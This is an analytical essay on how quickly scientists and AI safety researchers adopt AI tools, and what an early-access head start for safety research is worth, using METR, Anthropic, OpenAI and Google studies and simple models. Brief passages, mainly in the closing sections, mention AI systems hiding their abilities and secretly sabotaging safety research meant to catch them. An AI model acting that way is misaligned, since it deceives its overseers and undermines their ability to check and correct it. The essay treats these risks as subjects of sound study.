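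METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Others started an agent on a task and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long the task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably helped these developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much more.

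METR has proposed several alternatives to this design. One is a shorter, better-paid experiment, in which fewer people might drop out or hold back tasks. Another is to give every developer the same fixed tasks, although these would be less like their real work. A third is to have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing, but even fewer enthusiasts would then agree to take part. If METR had waited until 2026 to run its first trial, it might never have obtained a clean measurement. Researchers who want to measure how much a new tool helps may therefore have to do so before most people have adopted it.

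Surveys are cheaper, but they tend to produce much higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, about half of whom regularly used Claude Code, how AI had affected their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The two measures differ partly because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, an agent might take ten minutes to build an interactive chart that would have taken a researcher two days by hand, but the chart may hardly matter to the project.

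Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see the public results of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial mostly covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the developers in the trial had also felt faster than they were.

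Daniotti and colleagues used public code to estimate a much smaller effect, with AI increasing developers' quarterly commits by 3.6%. Less experienced programmers used AI the most, but the gains went to experienced ones. Commits are a rough measure of output, because programmers can split the same work into more of them. The data also end before most programmers began using agents.

### AI researchers and safety researchers

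AI researchers probably adopt coding agents at least as quickly as other programmers, since they write code every day and understand the models. Some work at companies that build agents and can use them before release. But none of these surveys reports an adoption rate for AI researchers or for the safety researchers among them. METR's respondents included 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, but these categories also include people who don't work on AI.

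The closest evidence comes from METR's staff, whose tests of AI systems are a form of safety research. In an exploratory study, METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026, or about 760 per person. These seven had clearly adopted the tool by then, but seven people from one organisation are not enough to show how common this was among safety researchers, especially as METR studies coding agents.

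To estimate how much time the seven had saved, the study had an AI model read a summary of each session and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. This was between 1.5 and 13 times as long as the person had actually spent, depending on the person. The one with the highest figure usually had more than two agents working at once. METR treats the results as upper limits, because the model tended to overestimate the time people would have needed and some of the work wasn't worth doing by hand. The gain over a whole working day is also smaller, because people do other things besides coding. Someone who codes for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, or 2.5 times as much.

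In METR's larger survey, its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about its first trial and corrected for the usual tendency to overestimate gains from AI. They may have corrected too much, or AI may be less useful for their work. If AI is less useful for their work and other safety researchers do similar work, that would matter more to those researchers than when they started using agents.

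METR has urged AI companies to survey their staff about how much AI adds to their work. If safety organisations asked their own staff the same questions at the same time, comparing the answers would help show whether safety researchers benefit from coding agents before others do.

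## How far AI has spread across the sciences

In 2026 nearly half of the scientists in a Google survey said they used AI every day. But only about 1.5% of scientific papers from 2024 applied a large pretrained foundation model such as GPT-4 or AlphaFold 2. Both figures could be right, because they differ in year, in whom they cover and in what they count as use.

### Daily users and published papers

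The survey is part of a larger study by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*. They asked more than 600 scientists about "some form of AI", so a scientist who has a chatbot correct her English every day counts as a daily user. The 1.5% comes from Trišović and colleagues, most of whom work at MIT FutureTech, a research group. They would count one of that scientist's papers only if it cited a foundation model and the text around the citation showed that she had applied the model.

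Suppose five of the ten people in a laboratory use a chatbot every day for letters, grammar and bits of code, but none of the laboratory's 20 papers cites a model. A survey would show 50% daily use, even though a count of papers citing models would be zero.

Some authors don't declare uses of AI that they should. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann as saying that most journals allow AI in writing if authors declare it, but few authors do. Authors don't need to report everything a chatbot did, since details such as punctuation fixes aren't needed to repeat an experiment.

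The two-year difference probably explains little of the gap. The share of papers that apply a foundation model grew from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024, about 50% a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to only about 3.4%. The survey may also have attracted AI enthusiasts, which could explain more of the gap. But even if daily use among all scientists were a fifth of what the survey found, it would still be about 10%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from different definitions of use.

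### Foundation models in half a million papers

Trišović and colleagues started with a catalogue of 1,629 foundation models released by 2024 and found 522,248 papers that cite them. They then used an AI model to classify about 1.4 million citations, each with three sentences of context, by whether the paper only mentioned the foundation model, used it unchanged, or customised it by training it further. They counted a paper as adopting a foundation model if at least one of its citations showed use or customisation.

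The AI model misclassified 2.8% of mere mentions as use and another 1.8% as customisation. If these errors were independent, a paper with ten mere mentions would have a 38% chance of wrongly counting as adoption under this rule (1 − 0.954¹⁰). The team estimated such errors by labelling samples by hand and reduced its totals accordingly. It could read only free-to-access papers, so it gave them extra weight to represent the rest.

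Most of the growth came from papers that used models unchanged, which rose from 0.05% to 1.1% of all papers. Papers that customised a model rose from 0.004% to 0.3%. Foundation models are still much less common than established tools such as microscopy, which is used in 36% of biomedical studies, according to an estimate cited by Trišović and colleagues.

The use of foundation models varies widely between fields. In 2024, 38% of linguistics papers applied one, compared with 19% in computer science, 4.3% in engineering, 1.7% in biology, 0.9% in chemistry and 0.5% in physics. Use grew fastest in chemistry and biology, where it more than doubled each year over three years, though these growth rates are not corrected for classification errors. AlphaFold 2 made up 56% of the adoptions in chemistry and 41% of those in biology, so much of this growth may be due to one specialised tool rather than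 a general uptake of AI.

Scientists have also fallen behind in the size of the models they use, measured by the number of parameters, the values a model adjusts during training. In 2015 the average model scientists adopted was 5.4 times as large as the average new model. By 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average model scientists adopted. Scientists had started with image-recognition models that were large for their time, and kept using models of about that size while developers built much larger ones.

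Trišović and colleagues think cost and technical difficulty may explain why scientists use smaller models, though a small model may also be good enough for some tasks, such as counting cells in photographs. They found that papers using larger models appear in more influential journals and attract more citations, even after adjusting for field and year. That is weak evidence that larger models improve research, because well-funded groups can afford larger models and may also do more influential work for other reasons.

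### Why the models in papers are so old

The average age of the model a paper uses, measured when the paper appears, ranges from 3.3 years in linguistics and chemistry to 6.0 in physics. Trišović and colleagues don't separate out the part due to publication delay. In the engineering journals that economists used to study BITNET, about six months passed between submission and publication. The same delay would account for roughly 15% of the average age in linguistics and 8% in physics. If researchers also chose their model a year before submitting, the two delays together would account for roughly 45% and 25%.

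These percentages depend on old figures from one field and an assumed year of research, but other evidence also suggests that publication isn't the main cause. At least a quarter of the model adoptions in economics papers since 2023 involved models no more than a year old, so some researchers can finish and publish a study quickly. Computer scientists often post their papers online as soon as they finish them, but the models in their papers since 2023 were 4.9 years old on average.

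Much of the remaining age may come from researchers who adopted a model early and kept it. ResNet-152, an image-recognition model from 2015, was still the most common choice in computer science papers published since 2023. A group that adopted it in 2016 and still used it in 2024 would raise the average age, even though it waited only a year to adopt the model. In ten of the twelve fields with enough data, the average age is higher for papers since 2023 than for all papers since 2019. Scientists aren't necessarily getting slower to adopt models, because few eight-year-old foundation models existed in 2019.

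### A count across 46 fields

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, counted AI methods of every kind. They used an AI model to extract the sentences about methods from the abstracts of about 228 million works published from 1960 to 2024, and to label each method as AI or not. Human coders who checked 911 abstracts agreed with 83% of the model's AI labels, and the model had found 96% of the works the coders identified as AI-based.

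By this count, 10.7% of works in the physical sciences and engineering used AI in 2024, compared with 4.4% in the life sciences, 3.8% in the health sciences, and 2.8% in the social sciences and humanities. The share was 23.5% in computer science and about 10% in neuroscience, but below 1% in education. In most fields, the share rose slowly for decades, then began growing rapidly around 2015 or 2016.

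These shares are higher than 1.5% for two reasons. Castro-Torres and colleagues count small neural networks that a laboratory trains from scratch, which are not foundation models. They also divide by the number of works that report any method, which excludes purely theoretical papers, while Trišović and colleagues divide by all publications.

Even so, the shares are probably too low, since many abstracts don't mention AI that the researchers used. Castro-Torres and colleagues compared abstracts with methods sections for about 348,000 articles in the journal *PLOS ONE*, and found AI in 2.1% of the abstracts and 7.6% of the methods sections. In the social sciences and humanities, the shares were 2.4% and 11.2%. The higher figures may include more false positives, which the team did not check for, and *PLOS ONE* publishes an unusually large amount of quantitative work. But using methods sections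 instead of abstracts more than tripled the overall share, so comparing adoption rates from studies with different methods is risky.

### Three companies study their own users

In autumn 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, each published a study of how scientists use AI. Each company had a commercial interest in finding that its product is popular and useful, but their usage records are still valuable because they include uses that scientists never mention in papers.

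Google's study combines the survey with about 15 million Gemini interactions and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. To find the scientific interactions, Codreanu and colleagues removed private and educational ones, kept the occupations in which most research takes place, and then removed non-scientific work. They found that scientists use general language models mainly for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and tend to use specialised models to predict, generate or classify data in their own field. The surveyed scientists used specialised models about as much as they used coding assistants.

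Respondents reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. The study did not measure the time saved directly. Ana Trišović and Neil Thompson worked on both this study and the count of foundation models in papers, so the two are not fully independent.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 scientists who had joined an OpenAI programme that gives academics free access to ChatGPT. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, says reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication another 27%. About 68% of the scientists had sent at least three messages about developing research ideas.

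In a survey of 251 participants, scientists estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI at the same quality. According to 许, they thought coding would take nearly three times as long without it. The participants had chosen to join an AI programme, and Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told reporters that AI enthusiasts are especially bad at judging their own productivity. METR's first trial partly supports this, because its programmers felt faster when they were slower. To protect privacy, OpenAI's researchers used software to sort messages and did not read them, so they could not check the results by hand.

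The OpenAI and Google estimates are compatible, though they look very different. A scientist who works with AI for about eight hours a week, at 1.9 times the normal speed, does work that would otherwise take fifteen hours, and so saves seven. The speed-up applies only to the work done with AI, which may be a small part of the week.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) also reports that respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and nearly all of them expected AI to bring it sooner. This shows that they are optimistic, but not that AI has sped up any discoveries.

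Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, about 129,000 with the general Claude assistant and 78,000 with Claude Code. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that the study included only people on individual plans, which excluded researchers using accounts paid for by a university or company. An AI classifier assigned each session to a field and a research task. In a test on 5,000 made-up transcripts, it got the field right 83% of the time and the task 69%.

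Anthropic compared Claude and Claude Code sessions with estimates of how researchers divide their time between research tasks. Data analysis accounted for an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time, but 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions. Writing accounted for 16% of their time and 32% of Claude sessions. Data gathering accounted for 28.6% of their time but only about 12% of sessions with either product. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) notes that scientists in an accompanying survey rated developing ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analyzing data.

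AI and machine learning researchers were especially heavy users of Claude. They are about 1.2% of the world's researchers, but their topics accounted for 5% of Claude sessions and 15.2% of Claude Code sessions, nearly 13 times their share of researchers. A few people running many sessions could have inflated this figure, but it fits the expectation that AI researchers adopt coding agents quickly. Anthropic doesn't separate safety research from capabilities research, so we can't tell from its data which group uses these tools more.

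### Experiments and checking

As analysis and writing get faster, other work limits the pace of research. The scientists in Google's survey reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall's article about that study, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI helps less in the laboratory. Similarly, Anthropic's usage data show that researchers hardly used Claude for tasks poorly suited to AI, which include most physical work.

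Suppose a biology project takes 12 weeks in the laboratory and 8 weeks at a computer. If AI halves the computer work, the project takes 16 weeks instead of 20. Even if AI did all the computer work instantly, the project would still take 12 weeks.

Anthropic applies the same reasoning to whole fields in an economic model. In one scenario, AI's present abilities roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. In another, AI automates every step that isn't physical, and output in those fields rises by up to 15 or 16 times. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. Anthropic presents these results as scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts.

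Checking AI's output also takes time. About 45% of the scientists in OpenAI's survey said that having to check or correct answers limited AI's value. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on about a third of requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise, so checking may take longest in the work where a scientist's time is most valuable.

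Some scientists may be checking AI-written code too little. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts in which researchers, mostly at American universities, described a programming task they had done with AI. More than half mentioned running the code, but few had used automated tests or asked another person to review it. A program can run without errors and still analyse the wrong column of data. Researchers' confidence in their checks was not associated with how they had checked, and depended more on how much they trusted the tool and themselves.

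Peer review could become another bottleneck if scientists write papers faster than referees can read them. AI might help referees keep up. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, though many journals restrict or ban this.

AI may also influence which questions scientists ask. Scientists in Google's survey reported a tilt towards safer questions, and Castro-Torres and colleagues found that AI-based papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. Scientists may be choosing topics where AI already works well, so neither result shows that AI made their research less adventurous.

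### Lags by field and kind of use

The table separates casual use, routine use, and use of the newest models. Casual use ranges from a single attempt to everyday help with grammar. Routine use means adoption for a particular research task. The last column gives the average age of the foundation models in papers published since 2023, which is a rough guide to whether researchers use the newest ones but overstates how far they lag.

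AI adoption can vary as much between kinds of use within a field as between fields. For example, economists adopted coding agents quickly, but the AI models in recent economics papers were more than four years old on average. How quickly a field adopted one tool is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it will adopt the next.

| Field | Casual use | Routine use for a research task | Average age of models in papers |
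|---|---|---|---|
| All sciences | Nearly half of surveyed scientists used AI daily within 4 years of ChatGPT's release | No single figure | 3.5 to 6.2 years, depending on the field |
| Social sciences | 81% of those surveyed had used AI in research about 3 years after ChatGPT's release | Over 1 year for coding agents, which 20% used more than once a week in early 2026 | 4.3 years (economics) |
| Programming and computer science | 79% of developers used AI tools 4 years after GitHub Copilot appeared | About 1 year for coding agents among professional programmers | 4.9 years |
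| Mathematics | No good measure | A few months for AI-written Lean proofs, among one small group | 5.4 years |
| Biology | No good measure | Under 3 years for AlphaFold 2, among crystallographers with no related structure to start from | 4.0 years |
| Chemistry | No good measure | 2 to 7 years for density functional theory, which is not an AI tool | 3.5 years |
| Medicine | No good measure | No good measure | 5.8 years |
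| Physics | No good measure | No good measure | 6.2 years |

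## How much progress a head start is worth

A field that adopts a new AI tool six months before another gains only the extra work the tool makes possible in those six months. If the tool makes research 1.5 times as fast, that is three months' worth of work at the old pace. That gain can decide whether a protection arrives before people need it, but only if it would otherwise have arrived slightly late.

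### A single head start

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, and it doesn't come from the literature. Safety researchers adopt a tool at month 0 and capabilities researchers adopt it at month d. Everyone in a field adopts at once, and the tool makes both fields m times as fast. One unit of progress is what a field used to achieve in a month, before it had the tool. By any month t after d, the fields have made this much progress:

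Safety: m × t

Capabilities: d + m × (t − d)

If a tool multiplies the speed of research by m and safety researchers get it d months early, safety research gains (m − 1) × d months of progress. With m = 1.5 and d = 6, it gains three months. It keeps this lead, but the lead stops growing once capabilities researchers have the tool too. Real fields adopt tools gradually, roughly along a logistic curve. If, on average, only half of safety researchers used the tool during the head start, the field would gain about half as much.

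The lead is shorter in calendar time. Researchers who work 1.5 times as fast need two months to do what used to take three, so the head start brings a result forward by two months. If later tools made research ten times as fast, anyone who missed the head start could catch up on that work in nine days. Competition from commercial developers might erode a lead more slowly, since Forethought suggests the market could take a year or two to adjust.

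The factor m also has to be relative to whatever the other field already uses. Suppose both fields already work at 1.5 times their pre-AI speed, and a new model would raise that to 1.8 times. Six months of exclusive access to the new model is then worth (1.8 − 1.5) × 6, or 1.8 months of pre-AI work. Estimates of the total speedup from AI therefore overstate the value of getting one new model early.

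### If capabilities research gains more

The two fields may not get the same speed-up. Suppose the tool makes safety research s times as fast and capabilities research c times as fast, where c is larger than s. Safety research gains a lead of s − 1 months of progress each month until capabilities researchers adopt the tool, d months after safety researchers do. The lead then peaks at (s − 1) × d and shrinks by c − s each month. It is gone (c − 1) × d / (c − s) months after safety researchers adopted the tool.

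With s = 1.5, c = 2 and d = 6, the lead peaks at three months of progress and is gone at month 12. The last column of the table gives the result if both fields had adopted the tool at month 6.

| Month | Safety progress | Capabilities progress | Safety's lead | Lead without a head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 | 18 | 18 | 0 | −3 |
| 18 | 27 | 30 | −3 | −6 |
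| 24 | 36 | 42 | −6 | −9 |

From month 6 on, safety research stays three months ahead of where it would have been without the head start, even after the lead disappears. But that gain can't make up for a tool that keeps helping the other field more. Doubling the head start to 12 months only postpones the crossover to month 24.

### A head start on every new tool

Safety researchers would work faster if they got each new tool early. Suppose AI improvements double research speed every year, and safety researchers always adopt them three months before capabilities researchers do. At any moment, safety researchers work at the speed capabilities researchers will reach three months later, which makes them about 19% faster (2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19).

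After one year, safety researchers would be 3.3 months ahead, measured in months of work at the original speed, and after two years nearly 10 months ahead. On the calendar, though, they would never be more than three months ahead, because capabilities researchers would be speeding up as well. The advantage depends on how quickly AI improves. If research speed doubled only every four years, the same three-month head start would make safety researchers about 4% faster.

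### Getting the same gain by hiring

A funder could also try to speed up safety research by 19% by paying for more researchers. That would take more than 19% more people, because some of them would repeat one another's work or wait for one another's results. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Trammell also points out that a second copy of the same research paper is worth almost nothing, whereas doubling a factory's inputs can produce twice as many goods.

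Economists often represent this by making research speed proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power below 1. If the power is 0.5, a field needs four times as many people to go twice as fast. It would need 41% more people to match the 19%, or 410 extra researchers in a field of 1,000. With a more pessimistic power of 0.4, it would need 54% more. At a power of 0.5, the field would need 2.25 times its staff for six months to match the single six-month head start with m = 1.5.

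New researchers also need training, which takes up their colleagues' time. But they can stay after the head start ends, and they can use the AI tools too, so hiring and early adoption add to each other.

The comparison favours early adoption only if the tool makes each researcher faster. Running hundreds of AI agents at once is more like hiring more researchers. Agents need less training than people and can share everything they learn, but copies of one model tend to miss the same things. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

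### How large the speed-up could be

All of these results depend on m. Technical workers in METR's survey reported a threefold speed-up, which would make a six-month head start worth 12 months. They reported smaller increases in the value of their work, which would make the head start worth only 2.4 to 6 months. METR thinks the value figures are closer to what matters for research progress. Speed figures can also miss valuable tasks that nobody could have done without AI.

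Even a very fast tool has a limited effect if it helps with only part of the work. Engineers call this Amdahl's law:

m = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work the tool can speed up, and k is how many times faster the tool makes that work. Suppose a team studying why AI models deceive people spends 10 weeks writing code, 6 weeks waiting for experiments and 4 weeks working out what the results mean. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, the project takes 12 weeks instead of 20, so m is 1.67 and a six-month head start is worth four months. If the coding took no time at all, m would be 2 and the head start would be worth six months.

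Blekhman gives a more discouraging example in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. Six months of exclusive access to such a tool would be worth nine or ten days of extra progress.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same project in the same way. When coding takes much less work, they may instead run extra analyses or choose projects that need more code. Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, therefore treats the strength of bottlenecks as something to measure in each field, along with the share of tasks that AI performs and how productive it is at them.

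Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day as before 2025, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the increase meant for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and other work were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only have doubled their output, including code. The amount of code rose far more than that, so either the extra code was worth writing or people were writing a lot of code they didn't need.

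Kwa assumed that research output is proportional to code^β × other work^(1 − β), where β is the share of time that researchers originally spent coding. If β is one half and AI speeds up only coding, eight times the code gives √8, or 2.83, times the research. The result hardly changes if extra code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would also free a lot of their time for other work.

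The share of time spent coding matters much more. The formula gives 1.9 times the research when β is 30% and 4.3 times when β is 70%. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this estimate was very imprecise. Adjusting for that, and for AI helping less with important code, brings Kwa's figure down to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

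Researchers who work faster still have to wait for their experiments to run. Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers what would happen if AI labour became abundant. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, accounts for this with another formula. Greenblatt takes the speed of AI research to be roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour is how fast the staff work and compute is the computing power for experiments. If staff work four times as fast with the same computing power, research speeds up only about 2.15 times. The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt thinks 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would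 make research 1.5 or 2.6 times as fast.

In April 2026 Greenblatt guessed that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast. Under the formula, research would then go 1.27 times as fast as before, while Kwa's estimate of 2.83 gives 1.77 times. A six-month head start would therefore be worth between 1.6 and 4.6 months of extra progress, or less if the other field already had the previous model. Both estimates are for a company that mostly does capabilities research, so they may not fit safety research.

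We can use the same figures to roughly check the assumption that research speed doubles every year. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 8 times two quarters later. Under the two formulas, research speed rose from about 1.3 to 1.8 times its old level over that period, a rate close to doubling every year. But the figures cover only half a year at one company, and they count lines of code.

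A field's size also matters if AI adds to people's work instead of multiplying it. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts these two possibilities. If experts spend their time directing AI systems, their results depend on how well they understand the subject, so AI multiplies their ability. If AI needs little direction, it adds labour. Suppose it adds the equivalent of 1,000 researchers to each field. A safety field of 1,000 people would work twice as fast, but a capabilities field of 10,000 only 1.1 times as fast. However, the larger field can probably afford far more AI labour, which could remove or reverse the smaller field's advantage.

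### When a short lead matters

In the first example, both fields end up 1.5 times as fast, and safety researchers start using the tool six months early. If a dangerous AI system needs 18 months of capabilities work at the old speed, it will arrive at month 14, because capabilities researchers do six months' work before they have the tool and the other twelve months' work in eight months. Whether the head start determines if the protection is ready in time depends on how much work the protection needs.

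| Safety work needed | Protection arrives without a head start | Protection arrives with one | Dangerous system arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | month 12.7 | month 10.7 | month 14 |
| 20 months | month 15.3 | month 13.3 | month 14 |
| 24 months | month 18 | month 16 | month 14 |

The three-month head start affects whether the protection is ready in time only if the protection needs between 18 and 21 months of work. If the protection would be late either way, the head start still shortens the unprotected period by two months. If the chance of disaster is 10% per unprotected year, it is about 1.7% for two months.

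Whether a needed result falls in such a narrow range depends partly on how the need for safety work changes as AI improves. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes this need as a safety tax, which is investment in safety as a percentage of investment in capabilities. At a 10% tax, a developer that spends $100 million on capabilities spends $10 million on safety. The tax needed to keep a technology safe can rise or fall as the technology becomes more powerful.

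A single head start can bring forward the solution to a problem that only needs to be solved once. For example, after builders learned to use fire-resistant materials, they could use them in much larger buildings too. Other problems are ongoing, like computer security, where each new kind of software gives attackers new ways in. For these, safety researchers would need a head start on one tool after another.

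Cotton-Barratt expects the required tax to start low, because weak technologies do little harm, and to peak before the technology matures, while people are still learning how to make it safe. The height of the peak probably matters most, followed by how suddenly it comes and how long it lasts. A short lead is most useful when the peak is sudden but small. For example, 100 safety researchers with a three-month lead have 300 researcher-months of work already done. That is enough if a jump in capability suddenly requires another 200 researcher-months, but if it requires 1,000, the remaining 700 will take them almost five months at 1.5 times the old speed.

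A head start helps only if researchers can do the work in advance. Cotton-Barratt notes that some safety research may be possible only once AI reaches a certain level, and some may take time to think through. Until a model exists, nobody can test whether it hides its abilities. For that kind of work, the useful head start begins when safety researchers get the model and ends when other people start to rely or build on it.

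A short lead is enough for some computer security work, but not all of it. Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, wants the security teams at AI companies to have new models about three months before outside customers, so that they can use them to attack and repair their own systems. That seems long enough to find and fix many weaknesses. But Hobbhahn also thinks companies probably couldn't carry out everything in the strictest published recommendations for protecting their models within two or three years. A three-month lead would make little difference to work that takes that long.

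Cotton-Barratt suspects that the peak for AI will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. By then, research might be moving very fast. If a new model raised research speed from five to ten times the old level, three months alone with it would add the equivalent of 15 months of work at the old speed. But capabilities researchers would also reach the next dangerous level sooner.

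Safety researchers would probably get less than this in practice. In a scenario that Greenblatt calls quite optimistic, they have one year with AI that makes them three times as fast and another with AI that makes them ten times as fast. They would do 13 years of work in two, a gain of 11 years. Greenblatt thinks they might lose half of that gain, leaving about six extra years, because it takes time to put AI to use, safety precautions slow the work, and safety research is hard to speed up.

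Halving the benefit in the first example would leave a lead of a month and a half. Short head starts could lose more than half their benefit, because some delays take the same time however long the head start is. A team that needs two months to connect a new model to its data and software loses a sixth of a year-long head start, but two-thirds of a three-month one.

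## Whether AI speeds up safety or capabilities research more

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how easy it is to check the results. AI should help most when researchers are trying to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test. It should help less with ordinary experimental science, where someone has to decide what to test and what the result means. It should help least with conceptual research, where people can do little to check an argument except think it through.

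Both fields include all three kinds of work. A safety researcher might train a chatbot to agree less often with users who are wrong, run experiments to find out why it agrees with them, or try to work out how to tell whether an AI system much smarter than people is being honest. A capabilities researcher might cut the cost of training a model, run experiments on which data help most, or think about what today's models fundamentally lack.

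Ease of checking matters because AI can produce ideas much faster than people can assess them. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes to a training program and one of them is good. If ten computers can each score a change in half an hour, they will test all 100 in five hours. An expert who needs a day to judge each one will take about five months. AI companies can also use automatic scores to train better models, as they did with Lean.

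How much AI speeds up safety research can change a lot within one project. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* is a post by a researcher whose team was trying to split a model's parameters into parts that people could understand. While the team was testing its ideas on toy models, the researcher estimated that better tools for existing AI models could make this work three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier. Two months later the team had moved on to real models, where each run took over three hours and the results were murkier, and the researcher lowered the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times. Both figures are guesses, and METR found that programmers are bad at judging their own speed, but the reason for the revision is convincing.

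If AI keeps helping capabilities research more than safety research, safety researchers will eventually lose any one-time head start. Carlsmith thinks that if AI labour can't help safety research to a comparable degree, people will probably soon build systems too capable for them to control, unless they greatly restrain development.

### Scoring ten research areas

Jan Wehner tried to forecast which areas of research AI will speed up first, and concluded that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times as fast before safety research does. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. It covers five areas from each field and rates them from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher rating means that AI can speed up the area more easily. Each factor has a weight, and an area's score is the weighted average of its ratings:

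Score = sum of (weight × rating) / sum of weights

| Field | Area | What researchers do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Dangerous capability tests | Find out whether a model could do serious harm | 5.93 |
| Safety | AI control | Prevent harm even if an AI system tries to cause it | 5.78 |
| Safety | Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 5.53 |
| Safety | Scalable oversight | Supervise AI on work that people can't easily check | 4.76 |
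| Safety | Alignment theory | Reason about how to make AI pursue the intended goals | 4.04 |
| Capabilities | Agent scaffolding | Build the software that lets a model act as an agent | 7.35 |
| Capabilities | Efficiency | Make models cheaper to train and run | 7.09 |
| Capabilities | Data generation | Produce and select training data | 6.22 |
| Capabilities | Post-training | Improve a model after its main training | 6.21 |
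| Capabilities | Pre-training algorithms | Improve the main training itself | 5.37 |

The safety areas average 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45. The next table breaks down this 1.24-point gap by factor, using averages calculated from Wehner's published ratings. A plus sign means the factor favours capabilities research.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Effect on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
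| Good feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Little dependence on computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| More engineering than new insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |

Capabilities research gets faster feedback. A capabilities researcher can often see within hours whether a change made training more efficient, whereas an alignment theorist may never find out whether an idea was right. Safety research is less limited by computing power. Extra AI labour can't do much to speed up researchers who spend most of their time waiting for computers, and this is a bigger problem for people who train large models than for people who write theory. These two factors nearly cancel, so most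 of the gap comes from other factors. One of them is sabotage. An AI system that secretly worked against its developers would have more reason to spoil research meant to catch it than to spoil capabilities research, and Carlsmith counts this among the most serious objections to relying on AI for safety work.

The lead of capabilities research over safety research is fairly robust to changes in the weights. Safety research moves ahead only if the weight on computing power rises from 2.5 to about 5.4, nearly half of the total. Giving all seven factors equal weight widens the gap, to 7.02 for capabilities and 4.34 for safety. Giving feedback zero weight leaves capabilities barely ahead, at 6.02 to 5.94.

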